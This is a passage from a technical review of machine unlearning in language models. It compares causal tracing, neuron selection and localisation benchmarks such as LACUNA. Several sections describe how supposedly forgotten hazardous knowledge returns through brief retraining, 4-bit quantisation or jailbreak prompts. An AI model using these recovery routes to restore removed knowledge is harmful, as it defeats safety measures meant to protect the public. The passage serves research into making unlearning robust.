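SCALPEL's success is also limited to favourable conditions. The models learned about the fictional authors in a short round of extra training, and the forget set, unlike dangerous knowledge, has a clear boundary because each question is about a single author. The method could also have learned mainly to recognise which author a text is about. Subtracting that feature would stop the model from answering questions about the author without showing where the answers are stored.

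SCALPEL is a filter at one layer, and Zehavi and colleagues state that it does not erase anything from the weights. Anyone who has the model can run it without the filter and get the old answers back. The researchers suggest using the features to guide permanent changes to the weights, which would first require working out which weights produce those features.

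## Does the place where a fact is read out show where to edit it?

Methods that trace content before editing it assume that the best place to edit content is where the model stores it. The first well-known attempt to locate facts in a GPT-type model seemed to confirm this. Researchers later found little connection between the two locations, first by comparing them fact by fact and then by using content whose location they had chosen.

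### Causal tracing

Causal tracing damages a model's input and then repairs one internal state at a time, to see which repairs bring back the right answer. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced it together with ROME, the single-fact editing method that preceded MEMIT. It runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle":

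1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers save the residual stream at every token position and layer.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the starting vectors of the subject's tokens ("The Space Needle"). The model loses track of the subject, and "Seattle" becomes less probable.
3. In the restored run, they repeat the corrupted run but replace the vector at one position and layer with the saved clean one. The later layers then continue from this partly repaired state.

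The effect of a state is the probability of the right answer $o$ that it recovers:

$$\text{effect} = P_{\text{restored}}(o) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(o)$$

Repeating the third run for every position and layer produces a map of the states that matter for the fact.

Meng and colleagues averaged these maps over 1,000 facts in GPT-2-XL, which has 48 layers. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state, at the subject's last token in layer 15, recovered 8.7 points, or nearly half. States in the last layers at the end of the prompt also had large effects, as expected, since the model makes its prediction from them. Meng and colleagues also restored feed-forward and attention outputs separately. At the subject's last token, feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and attention outputs 1.6.

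A restored state contains everything the model has computed up to that layer, so a peak at layer 15 doesn't show that layer 15 supplied the information. To investigate further, Meng and colleagues restored a state while holding the feed-forward outputs at that position at their corrupted values. Restoring states in the lowest layers then had almost no effect, while restoring states in higher layers worked about as well as before. The feed-forward layers in between therefore seem to be essential. Meng and colleagues suggest that these layers recall what the model has learned about the subject, which fits the stages of recall that Geva and colleagues later traced.

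They tested this account by using ROME to insert false facts at many combinations of layer and token. The edit worked best at the subject's last token, and carried over to paraphrases best at layer 18, close to the tracing peak. On 7,500 facts in GPT-2-XL, the edit made the new answer more probable than the right one for all of the edited sentences and 96.4% of the paraphrases. The right answer was still more probable for 75.4% of prompts about similar subjects, compared with 78.1% before the edit. Editing the "knowledge neurons" that integrated gradients select barely worked, raising the share of edited sentences where the new answer was more probable from 22.2% to 28.7%.

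The match between the two peaks is weaker evidence than it looks, because both are averages over many facts. They would also match if the middle layers were the easiest place to edit every fact, wherever the model stored it. Meng and colleagues conjecture that any middle feed-forward layer could store any fact equally well. If so, a successful edit at layer 18 shows that the layer can hold the new fact, but gives little evidence of where the model stored the old one.

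### Comparing tracing and editing fact by fact

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) made the comparison separately for each of 652 facts that GPT-J could complete correctly. The tracing maps varied a lot between facts. MEMIT edits GPT-J's early-to-middle layers, but many facts had their strongest tracing effects elsewhere, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

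For each fact and layer, Hase and colleagues restored the feed-forward outputs around that layer and measured what share of the probability lost to noise this recovered. In their Space Needle example, noise cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001, so raising it back to 0.4 would give a tracing effect of about 0.43. They then used ROME to insert a false answer at the same layer and measured the rise in its probability as a share of the largest possible rise. If editing works best where the model stores a fact, facts with a strong tracing effect at a layer should be easier to change there.

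At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. A regression with the edited layer as its only predictor explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success. Adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

These figures slightly understate how well tracing predicts editing success. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was very little variation for any measure to predict. The 94.7% probably reflects mainly the gap between the last layer and all the others. But tracing also did badly on outcomes that could vary more. For success on paraphrases, the choice of layer explained only 27.9% of the variance, and tracing added just 2.4 percentage points.

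Inserting a false fact may also be the wrong task, since tracing concerns a fact the model already has. Hase and colleagues therefore tried four other tasks, using four methods: ROME, MEMIT, and ordinary training restricted to one layer or to five. The table shows how much the choice of layer explained of the variance in success across the four methods, and the most that tracing added to the explained variance for any method.

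| Task | Goal of the edit | Explained by layer (%) | Most that tracing added (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Make the model give a false answer | 67.7–94.7 | 0.2 |
| Tracing reversal | Make it give the answer it gives when noise hides the subject | 6.7–75.1 | 1.5 |
| Fact erasure | Make the right answer less likely | 64.3–92.5 | 0.3 |
| Fact amplification | Make the right answer more likely | 38.3–90.5 | 1.1 |
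| Fact forcing | Make it give the right answer despite the noise | 34.5–69.7 | 3.2 |

Tracing helped most with fact forcing, which copies the tracing procedure but has little practical use. It was almost no help with fact erasure, the task closest to unlearning.

The result was the same for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. This counts against the explanation that the model spreads most facts over so many layers that any edit hits part of the fact. The result also held when Hase and colleagues replaced tracing with ablation of five neighbouring feed-forward layers at the subject's tokens, which is similar to how SafeLLM chooses its layer. In GPT-J, always editing the same early or middle layer worked better than following the tracing results for each fact.

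Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing shows where the vectors passing through the model carry information about a fact, whereas editing shows where a change to the weights can alter the answer. They suggest that a change in one layer can override information that the model gathers in others, so "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". They find it puzzling that so many layers could do this, because earlier work showed that arbitrarily swapping a transformer's layers greatly damages the model, which implies that it should matter where information enters the residual stream. Meng and colleagues had cited evidence that reordering layers changes little. Both findings could be right if neighbouring middle layers are roughly interchangeable and distant ones are not.

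Hase and colleagues' study has limits that matter for harmful content. It used short English prompts with brief factual answers, tested two older models of at most 6 billion parameters, and located facts only to within a few layers. Tracing did, however, correctly identify the subject's last token as the best position for ROME to target.

### Unlearning when the location is known

ROME makes a single calculated change, whereas most unlearning methods train the model for many steps. Lee and colleagues tested whether location matters for this kind of unlearning, using TOFU's fictional authors and two models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B.

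Lee and colleagues first compared three ways of choosing which 10% of the value vectors to train. One ranks vectors by activation size times value-vector length. MemFlex selects vectors whose gradient on the forget set is large and not nearly parallel to their gradient on the retain set. WAGLE multiplies each weight by its gradient on the forget set and adjusts the result for the expected effect on the retain set. As a control, they chose 10% at random. They trained every selection with negative preference optimisation (NPO), which makes the forget-set answers less likely than in the original model.

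Unlearning methods are hard to compare because any of them can forget more by damaging the model more. Lee and colleagues therefore measured the whole trade-off between forgetting and retention. They started from extraction strength, the share of an answer that the model can complete exactly when given the tokens before it. If the model needs the first three tokens of a ten-token answer to complete the rest, the extraction strength is 0.7. Good unlearning brings extraction strength close to 0 on the forget set and keeps it high on the retain set.

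They then mixed the weights from before and after unlearning in different proportions,

$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{before}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{after}},$$

raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. This gives a series of models that have forgotten more and more. Plotting retention against forgetting for the series gives a curve, and the area under it summarises the trade-off. A second measure takes the point at which the model's general usefulness has fallen to 95% of its original value, and records how closely its answers on the forget set resemble those of a model that never saw it. This score is on a logarithmic scale, where values closer to zero are better.

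| How the 10% was chosen | Llama: area | OLMo: area | Llama: forgetting at 95% usefulness | OLMo: forgetting at 95% usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | **0.529** | **0.582** | **−14.87** | **−14.13** |
| Activation size × value-vector length | 0.522 | 0.542 | −16.84 | −14.44 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | 0.508 | −15.97 | −16.53 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | 0.517 | −16.61 | −15.17 |

Random vectors scored best in every column. On Llama, their lead over WAGLE in area is smaller than the variation between random selections (±0.005), so it's safer to call that a tie. WAGLE was slightly ahead in area when Lee and colleagues reduced the selection to 5% or replaced NPO with RMU. It was slightly behind when they applied it to individual weights, as its designers intended. In all three follow-ups, random selection was better on the second measure.

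Location had some effect. In the main comparison, Lee and colleagues used a learning rate six times as high for random vectors as for those chosen by activation or WAGLE to reach a similar level of forgetting. The chosen vectors apparently had more influence on the forget-set answers, but editing them didn't give a better balance between forgetting the targeted knowledge and keeping the rest.

The three methods may have chosen the wrong vectors, as the tests with planted sentences suggest. To rule this out, Lee and colleagues used content planted in known vectors. They trained a model on the retain set alone, then taught it the forget set by updating only a random 10% of its value vectors. They then made it unlearn the forget set by training either the same vectors or a different, non-overlapping random 10%. They repeated the experiment with five random selections and four unlearning objectives.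 WGA makes the forget-set answers less likely, with more weight on tokens the model is confident about, and DPO trains the model to prefer replies such as "I don't know". The table gives the area under the trade-off curve.

| Objective | Llama: vectors that learned the content | Llama: other vectors | OLMo: vectors that learned the content | OLMo: other vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGA | 0.593 | 0.586 | 0.605 | 0.609 |
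| NPO | 0.619 | 0.625 | 0.639 | 0.638 |
| DPO | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.568 | 0.561 |
| RMU | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.439 | 0.437 |

Knowing the exact location made no clear difference. Over both measures, the vectors that had learned the content did better in 9 of 16 comparisons, about what chance would give, with p-values from 0.31 to 0.72. High p-values don't prove that two options are equal, and five selections would be too few to detect a small advantage. An advantage large enough to justify an elaborate search would probably have shown up. The result was similar on a second dataset of invented personal records, with areas of 0.482 for the right vectors and 0.473 for others.

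All four objectives work through the model's outputs or internal vectors and don't set target values for the weights. Even when training updates the right vectors, it might therefore miss the simplest solution, which is to undo the original changes. Lee and colleagues tried a more direct objective on Llama, training each feed-forward layer to reproduce the outputs it had before the model learned the forget set. Training vectors that had never held the content worked about as well as training those that had.

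In the planted experiment, all the learning took place in one set of parameters by design, so that set was responsible for the content, but unlearning didn't need to use it. Lee and colleagues interpret their results as a sign that no unique set of parameters is responsible, which the planted experiment doesn't quite show.

The size of the selections probably helped. Ten per cent of Llama-3.1-8B's value vectors is about 46,000 vectors, or 188 million weights, and the forget set has only 400 questions and answers. With a much smaller selection, it might be harder to compensate for a poor choice of vectors. Besides the artificial setup, Lee and colleagues note that they examined only feed-forward layers and adapted MemFlex and WAGLE to work with value vectors.

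### A case for selecting neurons

Some studies report that restricting unlearning to well-chosen neurons protects a model's other abilities. Agarwal, Pamnani and Hakkani-Tur (2025), in *SIMU*, select "critical neurons" with a version of integrated gradients, then train only these and the attention layers. On TOFU, their Llama-2-7B model answered 78.0% of the retain-set questions exactly, compared with 72.3% when they trained without the neuron filter. But it also still answered 20.0% of the forget-set questions, compared with 10.3%, so part of the gain came from forgetting less. The results were more convincing on the LUME benchmark, where the filtered version forgot at least as much and scored 0.71 instead of 0.62 on retained knowledge.

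These comparisons don't show that the choice of neurons mattered. Agarwal and colleagues compared their filter with no filter and did not report results for a random filter of the same size. In Llama-2-7B, the filter let training change 722 of 131,072 feed-forward units on TOFU and 1,870 on LUME. The total of 131,072 matches the number of output coordinates in the feed-forward layers, so these units aren't neurons in the usual sense. With so few of them trainable, most of the unlearning must have happened in attention, and leaving nearly all of the feed-forward weights alone may be what protected the model. In OLMo-1B, the filter let training change between 70% and 90% of the units, which is too many to count as a precise location.

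### Choosing neurons by the effect of the update

If location is a poor guide, one could instead choose which weights to edit by predicting what the unlearning step will do to them. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (Qian, Hong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score for this, after an experiment in which finding the right location didn't help.

Qian and colleagues taught Qwen2.5-7B invented facts through one of two routes: changing the model's own weights, or using LoRA, which leaves those weights fixed and trains small additional matrices. They then used a localisation score to identify which route each fact had taken. The score reached an AUROC of 0.981, meaning it ranked a random fact from one route above a random fact from the other 98.1% of the time. But when they used NPO to unlearn 36 facts through each route, the route that held the fact worked better for only 17 of them.

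Unlearning through LoRA worked better for 35 of the 36 facts, wherever they were, which explains the number more simply than location being no better than guessing. If half of the facts were in LoRA, as the paper's pairing of facts suggests, the better route would match the fact's location about half the time. The experiment therefore shows that one route was much easier to use, and that this outweighed any benefit from matching the location. Hase and colleagues found something similar in GPT-J, where which layer was edited mattered far more than which layer seemed to hold the fact.

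The proposed Intervention Score treats each neuron's value vector as a group of weights $g$. Let $u_g$ be the part of the planned unlearning step that would change this group. The score predicts how a small step would change four losses, measured on text to forget, text to retain, other behaviour that needs protection, and neutral text. For each loss $\ell_q$, the predicted change per unit of step size is

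$$e_{g,q} = -\,\nabla_g \ell_q \cdot u_g.$$

A positive value on the forget text means useful forgetting, because the model gets worse at predicting that text. A positive value on the retain or protected text means damage. The score combines the four:

$$s_g = \frac{e_{g,\text{forget}} - \max(e_{g,\text{retain}},\, e_{g,\text{protected}},\, 0)}{|e_{g,\text{neutral}}| + \epsilon}$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Suppose that changing neuron A would raise the forget loss by 3, the retain loss by 2.5, the protected loss by 1 and the neutral loss by 0.8. Its score is 0.5/0.8, or about 0.6. For neuron B the changes are 1, 0.1, 0 and 0.3, so its score is 0.9/0.3 = 3. B ranks higher although A has three times as much effect on the forget text. Because of the division, a neuron that affects almost nothing can still score highly if its effect on neutral text is close enough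 to zero. The prediction holds only for small steps and is made for each neuron separately. Qian and colleagues add a second stage that can replace some of the chosen neurons late in training, which improved results slightly.

In a test on TOFU with Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 2B, the full method scored slightly higher on average than random selection. The score was forgetting minus damage, and the lead was 0.005 with NPO and 0.007 with SimNPO, a simpler variant. Random selection beat seven of the nine other methods under both objectives, much as Lee and colleagues had found.

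Random selection was far less successful on LACUNA, a benchmark that plants personal details in known weights. It came ninth of ten methods with the NPO training objective and last with SimNPO, so the choice of weights can make a difference. But a score designed to find where the model stores the details came only sixth with both. The best choice also depended on the objective, as one method came first with NPO but eighth with SimNPO. On TOFU, only about a quarter of the neurons that the Intervention Score chose for one objective were also chosen for the other (a Jaccard index of about 0.14). A fact's location doesn't change with the training objective, so location alone can't determine the best place to edit.

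With a third objective, Gradient Difference, several existing methods outperformed the new one on average, and a repeat with new random seeds reversed one close result. The experiments support the principle of choosing weights by the effect of the update, but they don't yet show that this score does so reliably.

### How an edit elsewhere can work

A feed-forward layer adds up the contributions of its neurons, so any other active neuron can cancel a stored contribution. A model can therefore stop giving an answer even though the weights that encode it have not changed.

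Suppose that learning the forget set added $s_i$ to the value vector of each neuron $i$ in a set $T$. Unlearning may change only the value vectors in another set, $R$, by amounts $\Delta_j$. For the layer's output at token $p$ to return to what it was before, the changes have to satisfy

$$\sum_{j\in R} m_{p,j}\,\Delta_j = -\sum_{i\in T} m_{p,i}\,s_i.$$

Each token in the forget set adds one such equation, and each neuron in $R$ adds one adjustable vector. In Lee and colleagues' experiment on Llama, $R$ contained about 1,400 neurons per layer, while 400 answers contain many thousands of tokens, so an exact solution in one layer is unlikely. But similar tokens activate similar neurons, an approximate solution is enough to change an answer, and the change can be spread across 32 layers. Changes in earlier layers can also stop the neurons in $T$ from firing, which is how DPO bypassed toxic neurons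 in GPT-2. Later layers can subtract any remaining output from the neurons in $T$.

A variant of the two-neuron example used for SafeLLM's edit shows how cancelling a contribution differs from removing it. Neuron A stores the association, and its value vector adds 1.5 to the word's score per unit of activation. Neuron B has no effect on the score. One edit reduces A's 1.5 to zero. The other leaves A alone and changes B's effect to −6 per unit. The table shows the two neurons' total contribution to the word's score.

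| Text | Activation of A | Activation of B | No edit | A edited | B edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question from the forget set | 2 | 0.5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Same question in other words | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Harmless text that needs the word | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Other text in which only B fires | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −3 |

The two edits give the same result on the question from the forget set. Editing A also works when someone rephrases the question, but it removes the word from harmless text that relies on the same neuron. Editing B preserves that text, but it disturbs some other text, and anyone can still get the answer with a wording that doesn't activate B. These trade-offs may be why targeting the right location gave Lee and colleagues no advantage. They planted the forget set in ordinary value vectors that already had other functions, so training those vectors could damage unrelated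 knowledge as easily as training any others.

Their measures also couldn't distinguish cancelling knowledge from removing it. They kept the original vectors frozen when they trained the other 10%, so everything those vectors had learned was still there. Extraction strength depends only on what the model writes, so it wouldn't detect this.

Training the right weights doesn't guarantee removal either. In *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-18, a small image classifier, to forget one class at a time by giving that class's images random wrong labels. One version updated only the half of the weights with the largest gradients on the forgotten class, another updated a random half, and a third updated all of them. All three versions completely stopped predicting the forgotten class.

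Habbati and colleagues then averaged the networks' internal vectors for five images from the forgotten class and checked whether other images of that class were closer to this average than to the averages for other classes. On a dataset with ten classes, this identified 93.2% of the images after training the high-gradient weights, 93.9% after training random ones and 93.6% after training all of them. In a network trained from scratch without the class, it identified only 41.5%. Unlike Lee and colleagues, they tested directly whether the three versions were equivalent, and found that they differed by less than five points, a margin set in advance. The high-gradient weights for one class were also barely specific to it, overlapping with those for other classes about as much as with those for the retained images.

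They first attributed the equal results to the last layers, where the gradients were largest regardless of which weights they selected. But when they froze the last layers and trained only the earlier ones, the network still almost completely stopped predicting the class, and the internal test still identified 92.1% of the class's images. Moving the edit made no difference here to whether the class could still be detected inside the network, because the training objective only rewarded wrong labels. These are small image networks, and transformers may behave differently.

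## What happens when unlearning changes the wrong weights?

When unlearning changes the wrong weights, the unwanted content can survive and return later, the edit can damage harmless content, and the model can still pass a test of its output. In the two-neuron model, a single edit can cause all three.

On the wording used for tracing, neuron A adds 3 to the harmful token's score and neuron B adds 1. Suppose a second wording of the same request activates the neurons differently, so A adds 0.5 and B adds 3. A harmless sentence also needs this token, and there the token's score is 2.5, with 2 coming from A and the rest from other neurons. Since A has the larger direct contribution on the traced wording, an unlearning method might delete A by setting its value vector to zero, or go further and reverse the vector. The table gives the token's probability.

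| Text | No edit | A deleted | A reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traced wording | 0.982 | 0.731 | 0.119 |
| Second wording | 0.971 | 0.953 | 0.924 |
| Harmless sentence | 0.924 | 0.622 | 0.182 |

Deleting A barely affects the second wording, and it disrupts the harmless sentence more than the traced request. A developer who tests only the traced wording might keep training until the harmful token becomes unlikely there, with results like those in the last column. The model would pass the test but still answer the second wording, and it would rarely use the token in harmless text.

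Later training could also undo the edit by accident. Suppose someone trains the edited model on ordinary text that includes the harmless sentence. A fires strongly on that sentence, so training may restore A's value vector. Given the traced request, the model would then produce the harmful token with a probability of 0.982 again, even though nobody had retrained it on that request.

### Bringing forgotten content back

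A relearning test proves little if the brief retraining includes the forgotten answers, because even a model that had never seen them would then learn them. In 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger avoided this problem by splitting the forget set into two parts that share no facts. They trained the model on the right answers to one part and tested it on the other. Their question sets, described in *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, include a version of WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, without the questions that test skills or repeat a fact. Another set consists of made-up names with random birth years, which they first taught to the model. Knowing half of these birth years doesn't help in working out the rest, so if retraining on one part raises accuracy on the other well above chance, the model must have kept the answers.

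The result also depends on when during retraining one measures accuracy. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) uses the same design and reports the highest accuracy at any stage of retraining, because too much retraining can lower accuracy again. It averages accuracy over several passes through the data so that a single lucky result doesn't determine the figure.

*Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) measures the whole course of recovery. It retrains a model on 40 of TOFU's 400 forgotten answers for 64 steps, and at each check it computes

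$$y_t = \frac{p_t - p_0}{p_{\text{FT}} - p_0}.$$

Here $p_t$ is the average probability of the forgotten answers after check $t$, $p_0$ is their probability just after unlearning, and $p_{\text{FT}}$ is their probability before unlearning. A value of 0 means no recovery and 1 full recovery. The score covers all 400 answers, including the 40 used for retraining, so it could reach about 0.1 even if the model recovered none of the other 360. Adding a term that shapes the model's internal vectors to the unlearning objective lowered average recovery by 0.10 on Llama-3.2-3B.

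Content can also return without retraining. Companies often compress a model before releasing it, for example by rounding each weight to one of 16 levels (4-bit quantisation). In *Forgetting That Sticks*, Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) report that this compression removes the effect of unlearning methods that had a meaningful one, and that the methods whose effect survives barely change the model. The changes to individual weights were 47 to 828 times smaller than the scale of the rounding, so rounding can erase them.

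Ordinary output tests miss all of this. In *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures*, Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026) trained nine models to stop giving information about certain real people and things. They measured how often each model still produced the target's name, and how much probability it gave the name early in its response. An 8B DeepSeek model and a 3B Llama model never produced the name, but their early-probability scores were 6.19 and 3.06, compared with 0.02 for Mistral 7B. Mahmood and colleagues classify scores above 1 as "obfuscation" and scores below 1 as "true erasure". However, the cut-off is a rule of thumb, and a low score shows only that the model is unlikely to output the name, not that its weights have lost any information.

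How much this matters depends on the purpose. Ren and colleagues note that data-protection law may require real removal, whereas suppressing the output may be enough to filter harmful knowledge. But suppression offers little protection once a developer publishes the weights, because anyone can then retrain the model.

### Do the stored value vectors change?

Preference training made GPT-2 less toxic but left its toxic value vectors almost unchanged. *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that most unlearning methods also change a model's output while leaving the value vectors that encode the targeted knowledge almost unchanged.

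Hong and colleagues searched Llama-2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B for value vectors whose top words all concern one concept, such as Harry Potter. Each model has 352,256 value vectors. They discarded 30% of these, had GPT-4 rate the top 200 words of the others, and reviewed the best candidates by hand. They then added random noise to each candidate and kept it only if the model's answers about the concept changed a lot and its answers about other concepts stayed similar. This gave them 285 "concept vectors", all from the middle and upper layers.

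The table shows how unlearning a concept affected its vector and Llama-2-7B-chat's answers. The last two columns use BLEU, which measures how many word sequences an answer shares with the model's original answer. Identical answers score 1.

| Method | Cosine similarity to the original vector | Overlap of top words | Answers about the concept | Answers about other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient Difference | 0.999 | 0.988 | 0.131 | 0.235 |
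| DPO | 0.999 | 0.983 | 0.179 | 0.263 |
| NPO, feed-forward layers only | 0.999 | 0.983 | 0.245 | 0.303 |
| RMU | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.157 | 0.204 |
| MEMIT, maximum-entropy version | 0.964 | 0.813 | 0.036 | 0.349 |
| Noise added to the concept vector | 0.194 | 0.058 | 0.532 | 0.947 |

The first four methods greatly changed the answers but left the concept vector almost as it was. Restricting NPO to the feed-forward layers, where these vectors are, made no difference. Tiny changes to many weights can add up to a large effect, as they did in GPT-2, so the high cosine similarity alone isn't decisive. The overlap of top words is better evidence because it shows anyone can still read the concept from the vector.

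These methods also changed answers about other concepts nearly as much as answers about the target. BLEU penalises correct answers that are worded differently, so a score of 0.235 doesn't mean the model forgot everything else. Still, adding noise to the concept vector left the other answers almost unchanged, so it's possible to affect the target without such widespread changes.

Adding noise to that one vector cut the overlap for answers about its concept to 0.532, while doing the same to a random concept vector had almost no effect. Hong and colleagues conclude that the right vector is crucial for encoding the concept. But the noise was about five times as long as the original vector, judging by the reported distance and cosine similarity. When the neuron fires, it adds a large random vector to the residual stream, which could disrupt an answer even if the neuron only detects the topic.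 A random concept vector's neuron would mostly stay inactive on the same questions, so this control doesn't rule out that explanation. Setting the vector to zero would be a cleaner test because it wouldn't add noise.

Hong and colleagues also tried jailbreaks on the unlearned models. On plain questions, the average activation of ten concept vectors was 2.50 in the original model, 2.14 after Gradient Difference and 1.42 after DPO. Most jailbreaks raised the activation in the unlearned models, to as much as 3.51 and 2.92 respectively. The same jailbreaks also raised it in the original model, to as much as 4.02, so they don't specifically reverse unlearning, but the results show that prompts can reactivate vectors that unlearning left in place.

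Adding noise to the concept vector made Llama much more robust to attack. At settings that kept the BLEU score for other concepts between 0.7 and 0.8, the target's score under attack stayed below 0.05, at least 0.4 lower than with other methods. The advantage was smaller in OLMo. Hong and colleagues had chosen ten vectors that each captured an unusually large part of its concept, and the benchmark excludes any concept without a clear vector of its own, so the results apply to the cases where localisation should work best.

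### Editing where a fact is looked up

Causal tracing and similar methods rank parts of a model by their effect on its final answer. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, suspected that these methods favour the parts that pass an answer to the output over the parts that look it up. Editing the parts that pass it on would leave the fact in the model, where any other route to the output could still use it.

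Guo and colleagues tested this on Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, using the sports of 1,567 athletes. To find where a model looks up an athlete's sport, they trained probes to read the sport from the residual stream at each layer. The probes' accuracy rose steeply between layers 2 and 7 in Gemma-7B and between layers 2 and 8 in the others, so they took the feed-forward layers in this range as the lookup layers. Probes can't cover facts with thousands of possible answers, so for these facts they first found the parts of the model that act directly on the output, then looked for feed-forward layers that affect the output through those parts.

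They then trained different parts of the models to forget that certain athletes play basketball, using the same objective each time. The table gives the percentage of questions about these athletes that the models still answered correctly. The multiple-choice questions had four options.

| Parts trained | Original prompt | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup layers | 0.2 | 11.0 |
| Chosen by attribution patching | 0.0 | 76.7 |
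| Chosen by causal tracing | 20.1 | 84.9 |
| Chosen at random | 95.2 | 82.2 |
| All feed-forward layers | 0.0 | 27.9 |
| Whole model | 0.0 | 19.6 |

Models trained only in the parts that attribution patching chose would appear to have forgotten perfectly if tested with the original prompt, but they still picked the right sport in three out of four multiple-choice questions. Training the lookup layers worked far better, and so did training the whole model, so choosing a bad location was much worse than not choosing one.

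With four options, a model that knew nothing about these athletes would be right about 25% of the time. The 11.0% for the lookup layers is well below that, so the models may have learned to avoid the right answer. Training the random selection caused hardly any unlearning, but this may be because of its learning rate. Guo and colleagues tuned the rate for only three selections and gave the random one the rate that suited causal tracing. In their own experiments, Lee and colleagues needed a much higher rate for random vectors than for most of the others.

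Guo and colleagues also taught the models a false sport for 16 or 64 athletes, then ran the relearning test by training on the true sports of half of those athletes. For the other half, up to 63% of the true answers returned if the parts chosen by causal tracing had been changed, compared with about 20% if the lookup layers had been changed. According to the appendix, though, changing random parts, all feed-forward layers or the whole model was "competitive" with changing the lookup layers. Guessing among three sports would give about 33%, so 20% may mean mainly that the models were still giving the false answers.

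The retraining test was uninformative for the other tasks. When all the forgotten athletes played the same sport, retraining on half of them revealed the answer for the rest, so every version recovered fully. For more varied facts, no version recovered more than 7%.

As further evidence, probes could still read the original sport almost perfectly in early layers after edits guided by output tracing, but much less well after edits to the lookup layers. Part of this difference is unavoidable, because editing a late layer can't change what earlier layers have already computed. But the original information remains available to other parts of the model, which may explain the multiple-choice results.

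### LACUNA: unlearning with a known location

Guo and colleagues inferred where the models look up facts, but had no independent record to check their inference against. In LACUNA, published in July 2026, Boglioni and colleagues planted personal data in known weights, then tested whether unlearning methods changed those weights.

Boglioni and colleagues divided 1,200 invented people into six groups and assigned each group a different random 5% of a model's weights. They chose the weights individually from the attention and feed-forward layers, excluding the input embeddings, the normalisation layers and the last two blocks. They then continued the ordinary training of two models, a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3, on 3.4 billion tokens about these people, including questions and answers, and 4.3 billion tokens of ordinary text. Text about a person could update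 only the weights assigned to that person's group, while ordinary text could update every weight.

Neither model memorised the data to a usable degree when each group had only 1% or 2% of the weights. In the planted-sentence test, 0.1% of the value vectors was enough, but each copy of the model stored only one sentence.

Three groups form the forget set and three the retain set, so the weights that hold the data to be forgotten make up 15% of those eligible. The test covers email addresses, birth cities, phone numbers and driver's licence numbers. For each, a method has to make the model forget that detail for 100 people and keep a different kind of detail for another 100. Boglioni and colleagues used different kinds because some methods did badly when both sets contained the same kind. This makes the task easier, since a model can pass by refusing or garbling every question about, for example,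 email addresses.

To measure localisation precision, they compare two changes in each weight $\theta_i$, one from planting the data and one from unlearning it:

$$\Delta_{\text{inj},i} = \theta_i^{\text{inj}} - \theta_i^{\text{pre}}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{unl},i} = \theta_i^{\text{unl}} - \theta_i^{\text{inj}}.$$

Each weight then gets a score $s_i$. The simplest score is the size of the unlearning change, $|\Delta_{\text{unl},i}|$. Another is $-\Delta_{\text{inj},i}\,\Delta_{\text{unl},i}$, which is positive when unlearning moves the weight back towards its old value. Precision is measured by the AUC, the probability that a random weight from the forget set's 15% scores higher than a random weight from outside it. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. Boglioni and colleagues tried several scores and reported the highest AUC for each method, which biases the figures upward.

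They compared three existing methods with OracleGrad, which is given the true location and uses Gradient Difference to train only the weights there. SimNPO trains every weight, and MemFlex, in its original form, selects whole modules instead of value vectors. AlphaEdit, a descendant of MEMIT, is designed to leave the outputs for retained facts unchanged. The table gives the results for email addresses. "Tokens recalled" is the percentage of tokens in the forgotten addresses that the model still predicted correctly, and MMLU is a broad multiple-choice exam.

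| Method | 1B: precision | 1B: tokens recalled | 7B: precision | 7B: tokens recalled | 7B: change in MMLU (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2 | 0.500 | 37.1 | +0.2 |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 36.8 | 0.500 | 1.6 | −1.5 |
| SimNPO | 0.515 | 17.7 | 0.512 | 9.8 | −28.8 |
| OracleGrad | 0.915 | 1.6 | 0.911 | 1.6 | −1.5 |

None of the existing methods did noticeably better than chance at changing the right weights, and their precision was almost the same on the other kinds of data. SimNPO still made the model forget most of the addresses while keeping all the details in the retain set, but it lowered the 7B model's MMLU score by 25 to 31 points across the four kinds of data.

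Poor precision doesn't always cause visible damage. On the 7B model, MemFlex matched OracleGrad's forgetting and MMLU score, and the model still recalled every retained token. But the probability the model gave the retained answers had fallen to almost zero, compared with 99.9% after OracleGrad, so counting correct tokens did not reveal this loss of confidence.

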